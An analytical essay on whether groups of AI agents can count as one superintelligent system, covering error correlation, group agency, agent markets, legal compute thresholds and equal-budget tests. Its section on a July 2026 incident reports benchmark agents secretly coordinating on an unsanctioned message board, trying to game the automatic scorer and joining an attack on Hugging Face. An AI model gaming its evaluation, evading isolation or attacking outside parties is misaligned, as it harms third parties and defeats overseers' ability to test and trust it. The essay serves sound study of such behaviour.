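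A group can also use some of its members to check the others. Suppose a large program has 10,000 parts, every part must be right, and a copy gets each part right 99.9 per cent of the time. The program then works only about once in 20,000 attempts. If another copy reviews each part and corrects 99 per cent of the faults, the program works about 90 per cent of the time. But if the reviewers share the writers' blind spots and catch only half of the faults, it works less than 1 per cent of the time. Reviewers from a different model, or tests that do not depend on a model's judgement, could therefore help a great deal.

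Division saves no time on steps that have to follow one another, because the sequential part limits the overall speed-up.

### What software groups can do that human groups cannot

Groups of software agents have several advantages over groups of people. Genewein and colleagues emphasise that a company can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory. A hospital that needs 500 surgeons must find 500 people who have each trained for years. An AI company can have one instance study a hospital's records for a day, then make 500 copies that have all read them. It can pause the copies when there is no work and restart them later without loss.

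Agents can also communicate much faster than people. Current models can read several books in seconds, so agents can share long reports quickly. The 10,000 copies can all read the same file a moment after one of them writes it. In a human organisation, people never write down much of what they know, and much of what they do write goes unread.

These advantages could simplify management. If every manager supervised ten people, a company would need four layers of managers to reach 10,000 workers, and information could be lost at each layer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a coordinating agent could interact with every member directly. They also expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting aims than the employees of a company. But a planner that received a 300-word report from each of 10,000 copies would have to process 3 million words, which may not fit in its context window, so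 it might still need middle managers.

Exact copying also reproduces mistakes. If the instance that studied the hospital's records misunderstood an abbreviation, all 500 copies will misunderstand it, and they may confirm the misreading when they check one another's work. A shared file store can spread the error further. A human organisation is slower partly because its members have to explain things to people who think differently, but those people are also more likely to notice mistakes.

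### Ideas that no member would have

The main objection to collective superintelligence is that many ordinary minds may never have the idea that one better mind would have. Nobody expects a million chimpanzees to discover calculus, for example, however well they cooperate. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a masterpiece equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He thinks a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of a fast mind or a large group.

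By the search formula, if each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the necessary idea, one attempt from each of 10,000 copies gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one has it. If each copy's chance is one in a billion, the group's chance is only 1 in 100,000, and if it is zero, no number of copies will help. Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts at competitive programming problems helped some models but not others. With 10,000 attempts per problem, one small model went from solving 0.02 per cent of the problems to 7.1 per cent. Models from another family still solved none, probably because their training had included less code.

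The group must also recognise the idea when a member has it. Members that could never have thought of a theory may also be unable to see why it is better than the existing one, and they would then vote against it. A decisive experiment would help, but the group would first have to consider the theory worth testing.

People in this dispute often cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. Each side had a day for each move. Four strong young players recommended moves, people discussed them on a public forum, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

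Kasparov's win is weak evidence that one excellent mind is better than 50,000 ordinary ones. The game was very close, and he said that he had never put so much effort into any other. He also had the white pieces, which carry a small advantage, and the World discussed its plans in public. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the team played far above its typical member's level. It is unclear how much of this came from numbers, because strong players did much of the analysis. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, found an early move that took the game into unfamiliar territory.

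One game is weak evidence either way, but it shows what good organisation can add. A vote among 50,000 people with no discussion would surely have produced a much worse game. Chess is also a poor task for a crowd because each move has to fit a plan, so one person's excellent attacking move can ruin another's careful defence.

The abstraction barrier, the possibility that AI trained on human writing cannot form new concepts, raises a more general form of the objection. Genewein and colleagues think it might keep a single instance near human level without stopping a large collective from becoming superhuman. That seems plausible for problems that need only existing concepts. But if discovering a new concept requires something that every copy lacks, the collective will lack it too.

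Whether a group can overcome this barrier depends on why the barrier exists. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because an experiencing agent has to connect symbols with the physical world. If he is right, adding more copies won't help. If the problem is only that the copies have learned from text, a group that could run experiments might find a new concept in the results and record it in the file store.

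Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity to describe what might be missing. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, and transformative creativity changes the rules or concepts themselves. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol was exploratory because it was a surprising move in an existing game, whereas inventing Go would have been transformative. Genewein and colleagues suggest that most AI achievements so far, including new proofs, belong to the first two kinds. Large groups should be good at both because they can try many combinations and possibilities at once, but there is much less evidence that they can produce transformative ideas.

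### What human science shows

Human science is the best reply to this objection. With much the same brains, people have gone from stone tools to particle accelerators by cooperating and building on earlier work. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof that runs to thousands of pages. Thousands of physicists and engineers worked on the experiments that found the Higgs boson. No individual, however brilliant, could have done either job in one lifetime.

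Great individual discoveries also depended on other people. Einstein used geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed, and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, helped him learn it. Several major ideas came to more than one person at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Once earlier work has supplied the ideas a discovery needs, the chance that somebody makes it may be much higher than one in a billion.

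This reply works well for tasks that people can divide into parts, where others can check the results and later workers can start where earlier ones stopped. Much of science, engineering, software and law is like this. The reply is much weaker for a novel that needs a single voice, a quick decision in an emergency, or a theory whose parts make sense only when one mind holds them all together.

Science also benefits from unusual people. A field with 10,000 researchers may include a few who think very differently, and the rest can adopt their ideas. Ten thousand copies of one model have no such outliers, unless chance leads a copy to an unusual line of thought. A model trained on the work of many brilliant people may be able to imitate several ways of thinking, but the measurements of correlated errors suggest that this variety is limited.

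Human history shows that groups can far outperform their members on many important tasks. It cannot show how human-level groups compare with a mind far above human level, because no such mind has ever existed. The gains that groups make may be enough if a superintelligence is required to outperform large human organisations, since those organisations also have difficulty reaching ideas that no human would have. That difficulty is a much more serious objection if a superintelligence is required to exceed humans as far as humans exceed mice.

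### Running the whole group as one program

One could object that a sufficiently powerful computer could run the whole group as a single program, simulating each copy for a moment in turn and passing messages between them as before. The program would give the same answers as the group, so a single system could do everything the group can, and there would seem to be nothing special about groups.

The premise is true, but what a group adds is a separate question. The program would contain the state of all 10,000 copies, the file store and the rules for passing messages, so it would be far more than any one copy. Even if the program can do something, one copy may not be able to. If the objection is right and no copy can have a certain idea, putting the copies into one program won't produce that idea unless their interaction already did.

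A computer that could run only one copy at a time would need 10,000 days, about 27 years, to do what the group does in one day. It would also need storage for every copy's working state while the others ran. The delay might be acceptable for a problem with no deadline, but it would make the computer useless during an epidemic or a cyberattack, or in competition with another group.

Another problem with the point about one program is that almost any set of agents could run as one, so this possibility does not show how intelligent a particular set is. The same computer could run a thousand unrelated conversations between an AI model and its users, although these do not form a collective, let alone a single mind. Given a detailed enough simulation, it could presumably run a human corporation as well.

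A single copy could also imitate the group without simulating it. It could attempt a problem 500 times, vote on its own answers, or read the court documents batch by batch and take notes. Given enough time, it might match the group on many tasks. The group's advantage on those tasks would then be speed. Finding out whether the group also does better for the same money requires a separate test.

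## When many agents count as one system

The 10,000 copies share a file store and take their work from one planner, so most people would call them one system. It is less clear where that system ends, because the copies may also buy searches from another company's agents, send hard cases to human engineers and read notes an older model left. The collective will probably do better on a test if all of these count as part of it than if only the copies do, and the difference may be large. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as part of the system before testing it.

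### Tests for the boundary

Someone deciding whether many agents count as one system can look for a shared goal, shared information, control over the members, consistent judgements, persistence when members change, and one party that can start or stop the whole. Each of these criteria is useful but gives the wrong answer in some cases.

A shared goal matters because adding up the members' work makes sense only if it goes towards one result. If all the copies are designing the same hospital, that counts in favour of treating them as one system. But two rival laboratories racing to prove the same theorem also share a goal, and they are two systems. One system can also have members with opposing goals. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer in a criminal court want opposite verdicts, yet both are parts of the court. The same would be true of a collective that told half of its copies to attack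 the other half's proofs.

Shared information is easier to measure. The assessor can tell one copy a fact that appears nowhere else, such as how much weight a particular floor can bear, and then give another copy a problem that depends on it. If the second copy's answer uses the fact, what one member learns can change what another does. However, sharing information is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to be one system. Thousands of strangers who consult the same encyclopedia share information without forming a system. A resistance movement is still one organisation if it divides itself into cells that know nothing about one another so that a captured member can't betray the rest.

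Someone who controls the whole group can direct it at a single problem. If the planner can move 3,000 copies from the hospital to an urgent flood defence, their combined ability can be used on the flood. But control isn't enough to make a group one system, since an air traffic controller can direct the planes of twenty airlines without making them one airline. It isn't necessary either, since an ant colony works as a unit although no ant gives orders.

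Persistence matters because a judgment that a group is one system should still hold after some of its members have gone. Identical copies pass this test almost too easily, since swapping one for another changes nothing. Replacing the planner, or exchanging a tenth of the copies for instances of a different model, is more informative. The test wrongly includes a bus queue, which persists all day while everyone in it changes, and wrongly excludes a string quartet that would never sound the same with a new cellist.

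If one party can start or stop all the agents, that matters mainly for practical reasons, because a court or regulator then knows whom to approach. It doesn't make the agents one system, since a cloud-computing company can switch off thousands of customers' unrelated programs. And agents running on computers in five countries might work closely together even if no single party could stop them all.

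Shared information and some way of directing the members' work seem to matter most when judging a group's ability, because without them nobody can apply the members' combined ability to a task. An off switch matters a great deal to anyone who wants to control the system, but it is poor evidence of the system's intelligence.

The assessor could give the group a task as usual and trace which parts contributed to the answer. If removing the other company's search agents makes the answers much worse, those agents belong inside the boundary, at least for tasks of that kind. She should apply this test only to parts that do cognitive work, since removing the power station would also make the answers worse.

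### Group agents and the discursive dilemma

Consistent judgements are central to the idea that a group can have a mind of its own. Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the second in light of the first. A hospital can meet these conditions if it has a forecast of patient numbers, a goal of shorter waiting times and the power to open new wards.

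List takes group agents literally because social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without attributing goals and beliefs to them, which he considers a provisional reason to think they have them. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or workers on strike. Strikers act together and may all benefit, but each worker's own goals are enough to explain what happens. A group can still be an agent, however, when its members disagree strongly about what it should do.

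List and the philosopher Philip Pettit base much of their case on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents must decide whether to approve a drug. They all accept that they should approve it if and only if it works and is safe.

| | The drug works | The drug is safe | Approve the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
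| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The group holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the drug works, that it is safe and that it should not be approved.

If each of the three agents settled each premise by tossing a coin, their votes would conflict in this way about 9 per cent of the time. In a very large group, the figure would approach 25 per cent, because both premises would win a majority about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members would accept both. Copies of one model would agree much more often than coin tosses would, but a project with thousands of connected decisions would still give them many chances to conflict.

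A better voting rule can't remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it has to do all of the following:

- work for any consistent opinions that the members might hold
- give every member the same weight
- settle each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

To be consistent, a group has to give up one of these. It could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, but it would then approve a drug that two of its three members would refuse. It could vote only on the conclusion and refuse the drug, but it would then have no agreed reason, because a majority thinks the drug works and a majority thinks it is safe. Or it could let one member, such as the planner, decide.

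If the group votes on the premises, we could not find out what it will do by polling its members about the drug. In this sense, the group has a judgement distinct from its members'. That judgement does follow from the members' votes by a fixed rule. But a person's decisions presumably follow from what happens in her brain cells, and we still find it useful to talk about what she decided.

Strategic voting is a more serious difficulty. Agents B and C both want to refuse the drug. If B falsely votes that it doesn't work, that premise fails and the group refuses, so the group's supposedly separate judgement is just what most members already wanted. Copies with a common aim have less reason to vote falsely than rival members of a committee, but copies working on different tasks might still do it.

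Consistency is an unreliable test of whether many agents form one system. A thousand unconnected instances of one model would often pass, because they have the same weights and so tend to give matching answers. Real organisations can fail, since governments often contradict themselves. The assessor would learn more by showing the collective its own conflicting votes and checking whether it resolves the conflict and then acts on the result. The planner's copies might do this easily, but the thousand unconnected instances could not.

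### Planners and markets

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish group agents, such as a fully automated firm, from markets in which agents with their own incentives trade. They think AGI might first appear in either form, as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, each below AGI. Their reason is largely economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialized agents, and common communication standards will let those agents find and hire one another. AGI of this kind would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, which makes it hard to say where it stops.

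A small market of this type already exists in a laboratory. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a population of agents with no central planner. It works as follows:

1. Each agent has a condition for waking up, a way of acting and a fixed bid. All the agents are instances of the same frozen model and differ only in their instructions.
2. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts.
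3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward that its own action earns.
4. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. Agents whose wealth falls below zero leave the population, and revised versions replace them. Wealthy agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

If the winner bids $b$ and earns a reward $r$, the payments change the two agents' wealth $W$ by

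$$\Delta W_{\text{winner}} = r - b, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{previous}} = b$$

Suppose an agent bids 2 and outlines a solution. A second agent then bids 5, which goes to the first, and earns a reward of 10 by completing the calculation. The first agent is 3 ahead, although it never earned a reward directly, and the second is 5 ahead. If an agent leaves the problem in a state from which no other agent bids to continue, it gets nothing back for its bid. Useful early steps therefore become profitable without anyone having to judge them.

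This organisation had some effect on performance. In the best run, agents limited to short outputs went from solving 15.9 per cent of a set of mathematics problems to 57.0 per cent. But the mean across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent reported for the same model working alone.

For an assessor, Qi and colleagues' agents clearly form one system, although the researchers describe it as decentralised and no agent assigns work to any other. One program runs every auction, and the researchers choose the reward, the rent and the maximum population. The agents do not choose their own bids either, because each bid stays fixed after an agent enters. The classification would be less clear for a market of agents with hundreds of different owners.

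| Test | 10,000 copies with a planner | Economy of Minds | Open market with many owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | The planner's current job | A reward that the researchers define | None beyond each deal |
| Shared information | A common file store | The current state of the task | Prices, and whatever sellers disclose |
| Control over members | The planner assigns work | The auction decides who acts | Contracts |
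| Consistent judgements | The planner can reconcile conflicts | A later agent may correct an earlier one | Nobody has the job of reconciling them |
| Persistence | Yes, if the file store survives | Yes, and replacing members is how it improves | Yes |
| One party can stop it | The company | The researchers | Only if somebody builds a way to do it |

Tomašev and colleagues propose agent markets with automatic circuit breakers, which would slow or halt trading if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped. They also suggest that such a market may be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because overseers can watch and regulate dealings between agents more easily than one model's internal reasoning. This advantage depends on the agents using the official channels.

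An open market has no obvious boundary, but smaller systems within it may have one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest mapping which agents interact and looking for stable groups whose members interact heavily with one another. If 800 agents out of 50,000 exchanged most of their messages with one another for months, an assessor could reasonably draw a boundary around those 800. She would then need to check whether they regularly solved problems that none of them could solve alone, since they might only be bargaining with one another.

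### Superintelligent services without a superintelligent agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI need not be an agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services with limited tasks than from one general agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite his model as a forerunner of their own.

Suppose a city wants a new tunnel. One AI service surveys the ground, another designs the tunnel, a third looks for faults in the design and a fourth plans the construction. Each does its part far better than any human firm could, delivers the result and stops. If there were services like these for nearly every cognitive task, a customer could get superintelligent work on almost anything. Yet the set of services would have no goal of its own, so it would fail List's second condition.

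If superintelligence is a level of ability, Drexler's services could qualify as a collective superintelligence without being a group agent. This seems right, so an assessor shouldn't require group agency for a system to count. A set of services that could design any drug on request would matter enormously even if it never formed an intention. The assessor should still record whether the group is an agent, because a system with its own goals may act without being asked.

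It is less clear that the services would stay separate. Someone has to decide which services a tunnel needs, notice when the survey contradicts the design and change the plan. If people do this, they may become the slowest part of the work, and customers will want a service that does it for them. A planning service that ran for five years, controlled a budget and could call on every other service would be hard to tell from an agent whose goal was to build the tunnel. Drexler's claim is stronger for short, well-defined orders than for long projects.

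### Companies and whole economies

If a set of services can be a superintelligence without having goals of its own, a large company may already seem to be one. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, accepts this conclusion. In a talk described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no individual can.

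One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, a Japanese manufacturing approach. Factory workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. No worker understood everything about making a car, but the factory got better at making them. Weyl is less interested in whether a system completes tasks as a human would than in whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to its own logic. On that view, many institutions are good candidates.

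One reply is that companies are slow. A team of AI agents might revise a contract in a minute, while a company's lawyers take a week. Companies' abilities are also very uneven. A car maker can design an engine that no engineer could design alone, but it can't play better chess than its best player or write a better poem than its best poet. Companies outperform individuals only at tasks that people can divide up, which is too narrow a range for superintelligence.

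Another reply is that companies are not AI systems because they consist of people. This matters in practice because a company can't copy its best engineer, and its employees can resign, talk to a journalist or refuse to do something they think is wrong. Without these differences, the reply could seem like a quibble about words, and List suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence.

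The choice of human standard matters at least as much as the choice of boundary. Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. An ordinary company could not meet that standard, because it would have to be far more capable than organisations of its own kind. If the standard were a single expert, many companies would meet it on a good number of tasks, and the objection would be stronger.

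The whole economy is harder to exclude in this way because it is larger than any organisation. But on most tasks it does no better than its best organisation, since that organisation does the work. It far exceeds any single organisation only where thousands of firms contribute to one product, such as a phone. People can buy things from the economy, but nobody can tell the economy as a whole to work on a problem.

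Even with a high standard, an assessor could cheat by adding agents to the collective until it passed. For instance, she could include every AI agent in the world and credit the group with the best result any of them had ever produced. An assessor can prevent this by requiring the group to receive every task through the same entry point, give one answer to each, and keep the membership she described before the test. An automated firm could meet these conditions, but the set of all AI agents in the world could not.

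### People inside the boundary

Most real collectives of AI agents will include some people. Tomašev and colleagues think such a group could still count as a patchwork AGI or superintelligence, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents control the objectives and coordination and people do only narrow specialist jobs or physical work. They admit that human participation otherwise makes the idea trivial, because people can supply whatever the AI lacks.

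Their condition about objectives seems too strict for judging ability. If a government asks the 10,000 copies to design a vaccine, the copies don't become less capable because a person chose the goal. The judgment should depend on who does the thinking after the goal is set.

The assessor can test how much the collective relies on human judgement by changing the people who work with it. Suppose the company has 40 senior scientists on call, and the collective completes 80 per cent of its research projects. She replaces the scientists with laboratory technicians who carry out written instructions and offer no advice. If the success rate falls only to 77 per cent, the scientists were mainly doing manual work. If it falls to 35 per cent, much of the success depended on their judgement, and any verdict of superintelligence applies to the AI and the scientists together, not to the AI alone.

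The assessor needs to run this test separately for each kind of task, because people may be essential in surgery but not in software. She also needs to look for unplanned help, such as an engineer who regularly corrects the planner's worst mistakes. Weyl would probably object to the test, since he thinks that AI systems separated from people lose the feedback that makes them safe and useful. That may be a good reason to keep the people in place afterward, but the assessor still has to know how much of the ability comes from them.

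### The message board of July 2026

People deliberately built the collectives described so far, but in July 2026 one formed among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each with its own task, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved came from one internal research model, and nearly all the rest came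 from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

By design, these were 1,200 separate systems. Their behaviour was much closer to that of one.

The agents certainly shared information, including mistakes. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to make the benchmark's automatic scorer pass them anyway. They came to believe, wrongly, that the scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had reached their answers. The belief spread across the board and shaped days of joint effort.

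The agents also shared a purpose, though mostly in the sense that each had its own reason to pursue the same goal. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack in its busiest period. Of these, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer, which might help with their own tasks. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. These groups overlap because an agent could have several motives.

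Some agents did more for others than self-interest would explain. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could use the results. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but appears to have given it up after another pressed it to keep its promise. This is good evidence of cooperation, but it doesn't establish that the board was a group agent. By List's reasoning, we don't need to attribute a goal to the board if each agent's wish to help its peers explains that agent's actions.

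Some agents directed others, but their control was partial. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. Other agents took the lead in coordinating the attack. But members could refuse, and at least one decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out.

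The agents also developed rules for making decisions together, but they had no reliable way of reaching a common judgement. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while the agent that owned it was not responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and let it keep handling the matter. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to hold off.

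Some of these habits outlived the agents that invented them. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method for signing messages that earlier agents had introduced to stop impersonation. But activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. The loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason for the drop, because the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer.

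OpenAI had started every agent, but nobody there had decided to start the group, so the test of who can start or stop the whole gives a mixed result. A company can have the power to stop a collective without knowing that the collective exists.

By 10 July, the board and its active users probably counted as one system for the purpose of judging ability. Wijk and colleagues believe that this system reached some results that even a very long-running agent of similar capability could not have reached alone, but they did not test this with a controlled comparison. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part.

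An assessor who tested one of these agents in isolation, as OpenAI had meant to run it, would have tested the wrong system. She can't tell which agents belong to the system from a design document alone. She needs to check which agents can actually reach one another, including through shared storage that nobody thinks of as a way to communicate, and to check again while the system is running.

### Legal thresholds that count one model at a time

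The main legal thresholds for computing power apply to each model separately. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its provider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. California also counts the computing used to modify the model later, such as by fine-tuning. These thresholds do not combine the training computing of different models that work as a group, and they do not count the computing that copies of a model use when they run.

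Suppose a company trains ten specialised models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each and has them work together. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, nine times the European threshold, but no single model reaches that threshold.

Copies of one model create a different gap, because the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts only training. Suppose the model behind the 10,000 copies took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and each copy uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. Together the copies use about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations a year, so after four months, training and running combined would pass 10²⁵. The figure compared with the threshold would still be 8 × 10²⁴, however many copies the company ran.

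The European gap is only partial. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and can consider the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and a collective could presumably count as one system under those rules. But they depend on the system's purpose, so they might not cover a very capable collective with a different purpose.

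It is unclear how much this gap matters today. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Qi and colleagues used, took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train by a standard estimate, roughly a fourteenth of the European threshold. Their results do not suggest that a population of such models is dangerous. If a collective needs expert-level members to become superintelligent, its models may well be large enough to cross the thresholds individually. The gap would matter much more if Tomašev and colleagues are right that general intelligence could emerge from many cheap specialists.

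Adding up the training of every model in a group would close part of the gap, but it would also cover ordinary products that call a dozen small models. Testing what the group can do when run as its owner intends would be more direct. Rules that require developers to evaluate a model could also require them to test it in groups as well as alone, and to show that supposedly isolated instances can't communicate.

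Laws based on ability don't require counting operations, but they still have to define what counts as one system. If a collective met the definition in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban and its members did not, the company could argue that it was running 10,000 separate systems, none of them superintelligent. A definition could prevent this by treating agents as one system when they exchange information about a task and somebody can direct their combined work. It would cover the planner's copies and the Economy of Minds, but not a thousand strangers' separate chats. The message board would be a harder case, because its coordinators were AI agents and no person had agreed to direct them.

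## Testing whether coordination adds anything at equal cost

In one day, the 10,000 copies use as much computing as one copy would use in about 27 years. If they do well on a test, it could be because they work together or simply because they used so much computing. An equal-budget comparison separates these explanations by giving a single agent the same resources.

Comparing the collective with one copy on the same budget helps the assessor learn where the collective's ability comes from. If the single copy does just as well, splitting up the collective would not remove the ability, and she should test the company's long-running single agents too. She cannot use the comparison to decide whether the collective is superintelligent, because a collective that outperforms every human organisation does so regardless of cost.

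### The procedure

1. Fix the tasks, the scoring rules and the tools before running anything.
2. Choose the budget, which can be a number of tokens, a sum of money or a length of time.
3. Give the whole budget to one agent, with the best harness and instructions available.
4. Split the same budget among copies that cannot communicate, and let a vote or a checker choose their final answer.
5. Give the same budget to the collective.
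6. Remove the collective's parts one at a time, and let the remaining parts spend what the missing part would have used.

Suppose the assessor tries this on 400 software projects, with $5,000 for each project in each set-up, and gets these results:

| Set-up | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 40% |
| Independent copies with a checker | 46% |
| The whole collective | 58% |
| The collective without its planner | 55% |
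| The collective without its reviewers | 52% |
| The collective without its file store | 47% |

The collective scores 18 points higher than the single agent. Independent copies that don't communicate achieve 6 of those points, and coordination accounts for the other 12. Most of the gain from coordination depends on the file store, since removing it lowers the score by 11 points. The losses from the three removals add up to 20 points, more than the 12 that coordination gained, because the parts rely on one another and a planner, for example, is of little use if no other agent can read its plans.

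She also needs enough tasks. With 400 projects, the standard error of the difference between two set-ups is about 3.5 points, so the 12-point gain is unlikely to be luck, but the 3-point gain from the planner could be. With only 40 projects, the standard error would be about 11 points, and even the 12-point gain could be luck.

### How the choice of budget can reverse the result

Either a single agent or a collective can perform better, depending on what we hold equal between them. In an invented example, an agent costs $10 an hour to run.

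| Set-up | Cost | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, short run | $10 | 1 hour | 30% |
| One agent, long run | $100 | 10 hours | 60% |
| Ten independent copies with a checker | $100 | 1 hour | 45% |
| Collective of ten, short run | $100 | 1 hour | 52% |
| Collective of ten, long run | $1,000 | 10 hours | 68% |
| One agent, very long run | $1,000 | 100 hours | 70% |

With a budget of $100, the single agent beats the collective by 60 per cent to 52. With a limit of one hour, the collective wins by 52 per cent to 30. The time comparison matters more to someone who needs an answer before a flood arrives, and the budget comparison matters more to someone paying for routine work. The fairest test of coordination itself compares the collective with the independent copies, because both spend the same money in the same time.

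Comparing systems at equal token use can also give a different result from comparing them at equal monetary cost. A collective that uses a cheap model for most of its searches may use more tokens than a single expensive agent and still cost less. The assessor also has to decide which tokens to count. Agents in a group use many tokens reading one another's messages, so a budget that counts only the tokens they write will understate the group's total use.

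A budget set in money needs a date because prices change. In the studies that Genewein and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, so a run that costs $1,000 today might cost between about $77 and $200 next year. She should price both sides on the same day, and she shouldn't assume that a system too expensive to matter now will stay that way.

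In 2025, Anthropic reported that Research, its system with a lead agent and several searchers, scored about 90 per cent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents typically used about 4 times as many, so it used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic attributed much of the advantage to the extra computing.

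### Comparisons at equal reasoning tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while working out an answer. The limit therefore did not count the messages that team members had to read. Each question required linking several facts, such as who designed a certain bridge, which university that architect attended, and when the university was founded.

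In the simplest team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers handled the steps one after another, and a final agent put the answer together. Other teams worked on separate subtasks in parallel, took roles such as fact-finder and sceptic, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose the best answer. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

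| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams produced a useful chain of reasoning, so the teams' lead there is weak evidence of how well they reason together. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was ahead on average. Its lead had almost vanished by 10,000 tokens, but the bigger budgets never gave the teams a clear advantage.

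The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often used less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed an average of 217 to 286 tokens of reasoning when it worked alone, depending on the type of result, and 483 to 565 as a team of sequential workers. The comparison therefore somewhat favoured the team. When Tran and Kiela set the limit at 2,000 and told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, its accuracy on the harder questions rose from 33.4 to 36.9 per cent.

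They explain the pattern with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that team members write after reading it. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since the messages come from $C$, they cannot contain more information about the answer than $C$ does:

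$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

An ideal reader of the whole context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

This is a good reason to expect losses when agents summarise for one another, but it leaves out the work a message can save. Suppose the task is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a certain 200-digit number. The number alone determines the answer, so a message naming one of the primes adds no information in this sense, yet it would save an enormous amount of computing. The argument also depends on one agent being able to read everything, which isn't possible in a court case with 5 billion words of documents.

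Tran and Kiela accept that real models use their context imperfectly, and they tested what happens when the context gets harder to use. When they replaced 30 per cent of the words with random ones, the single agent was ahead of the teams. The two were about level at 50 per cent, and the single agent was clearly behind at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Teams seem to help when it is hard to tell good information from bad, though few real documents are as damaged as the ones in these tests.

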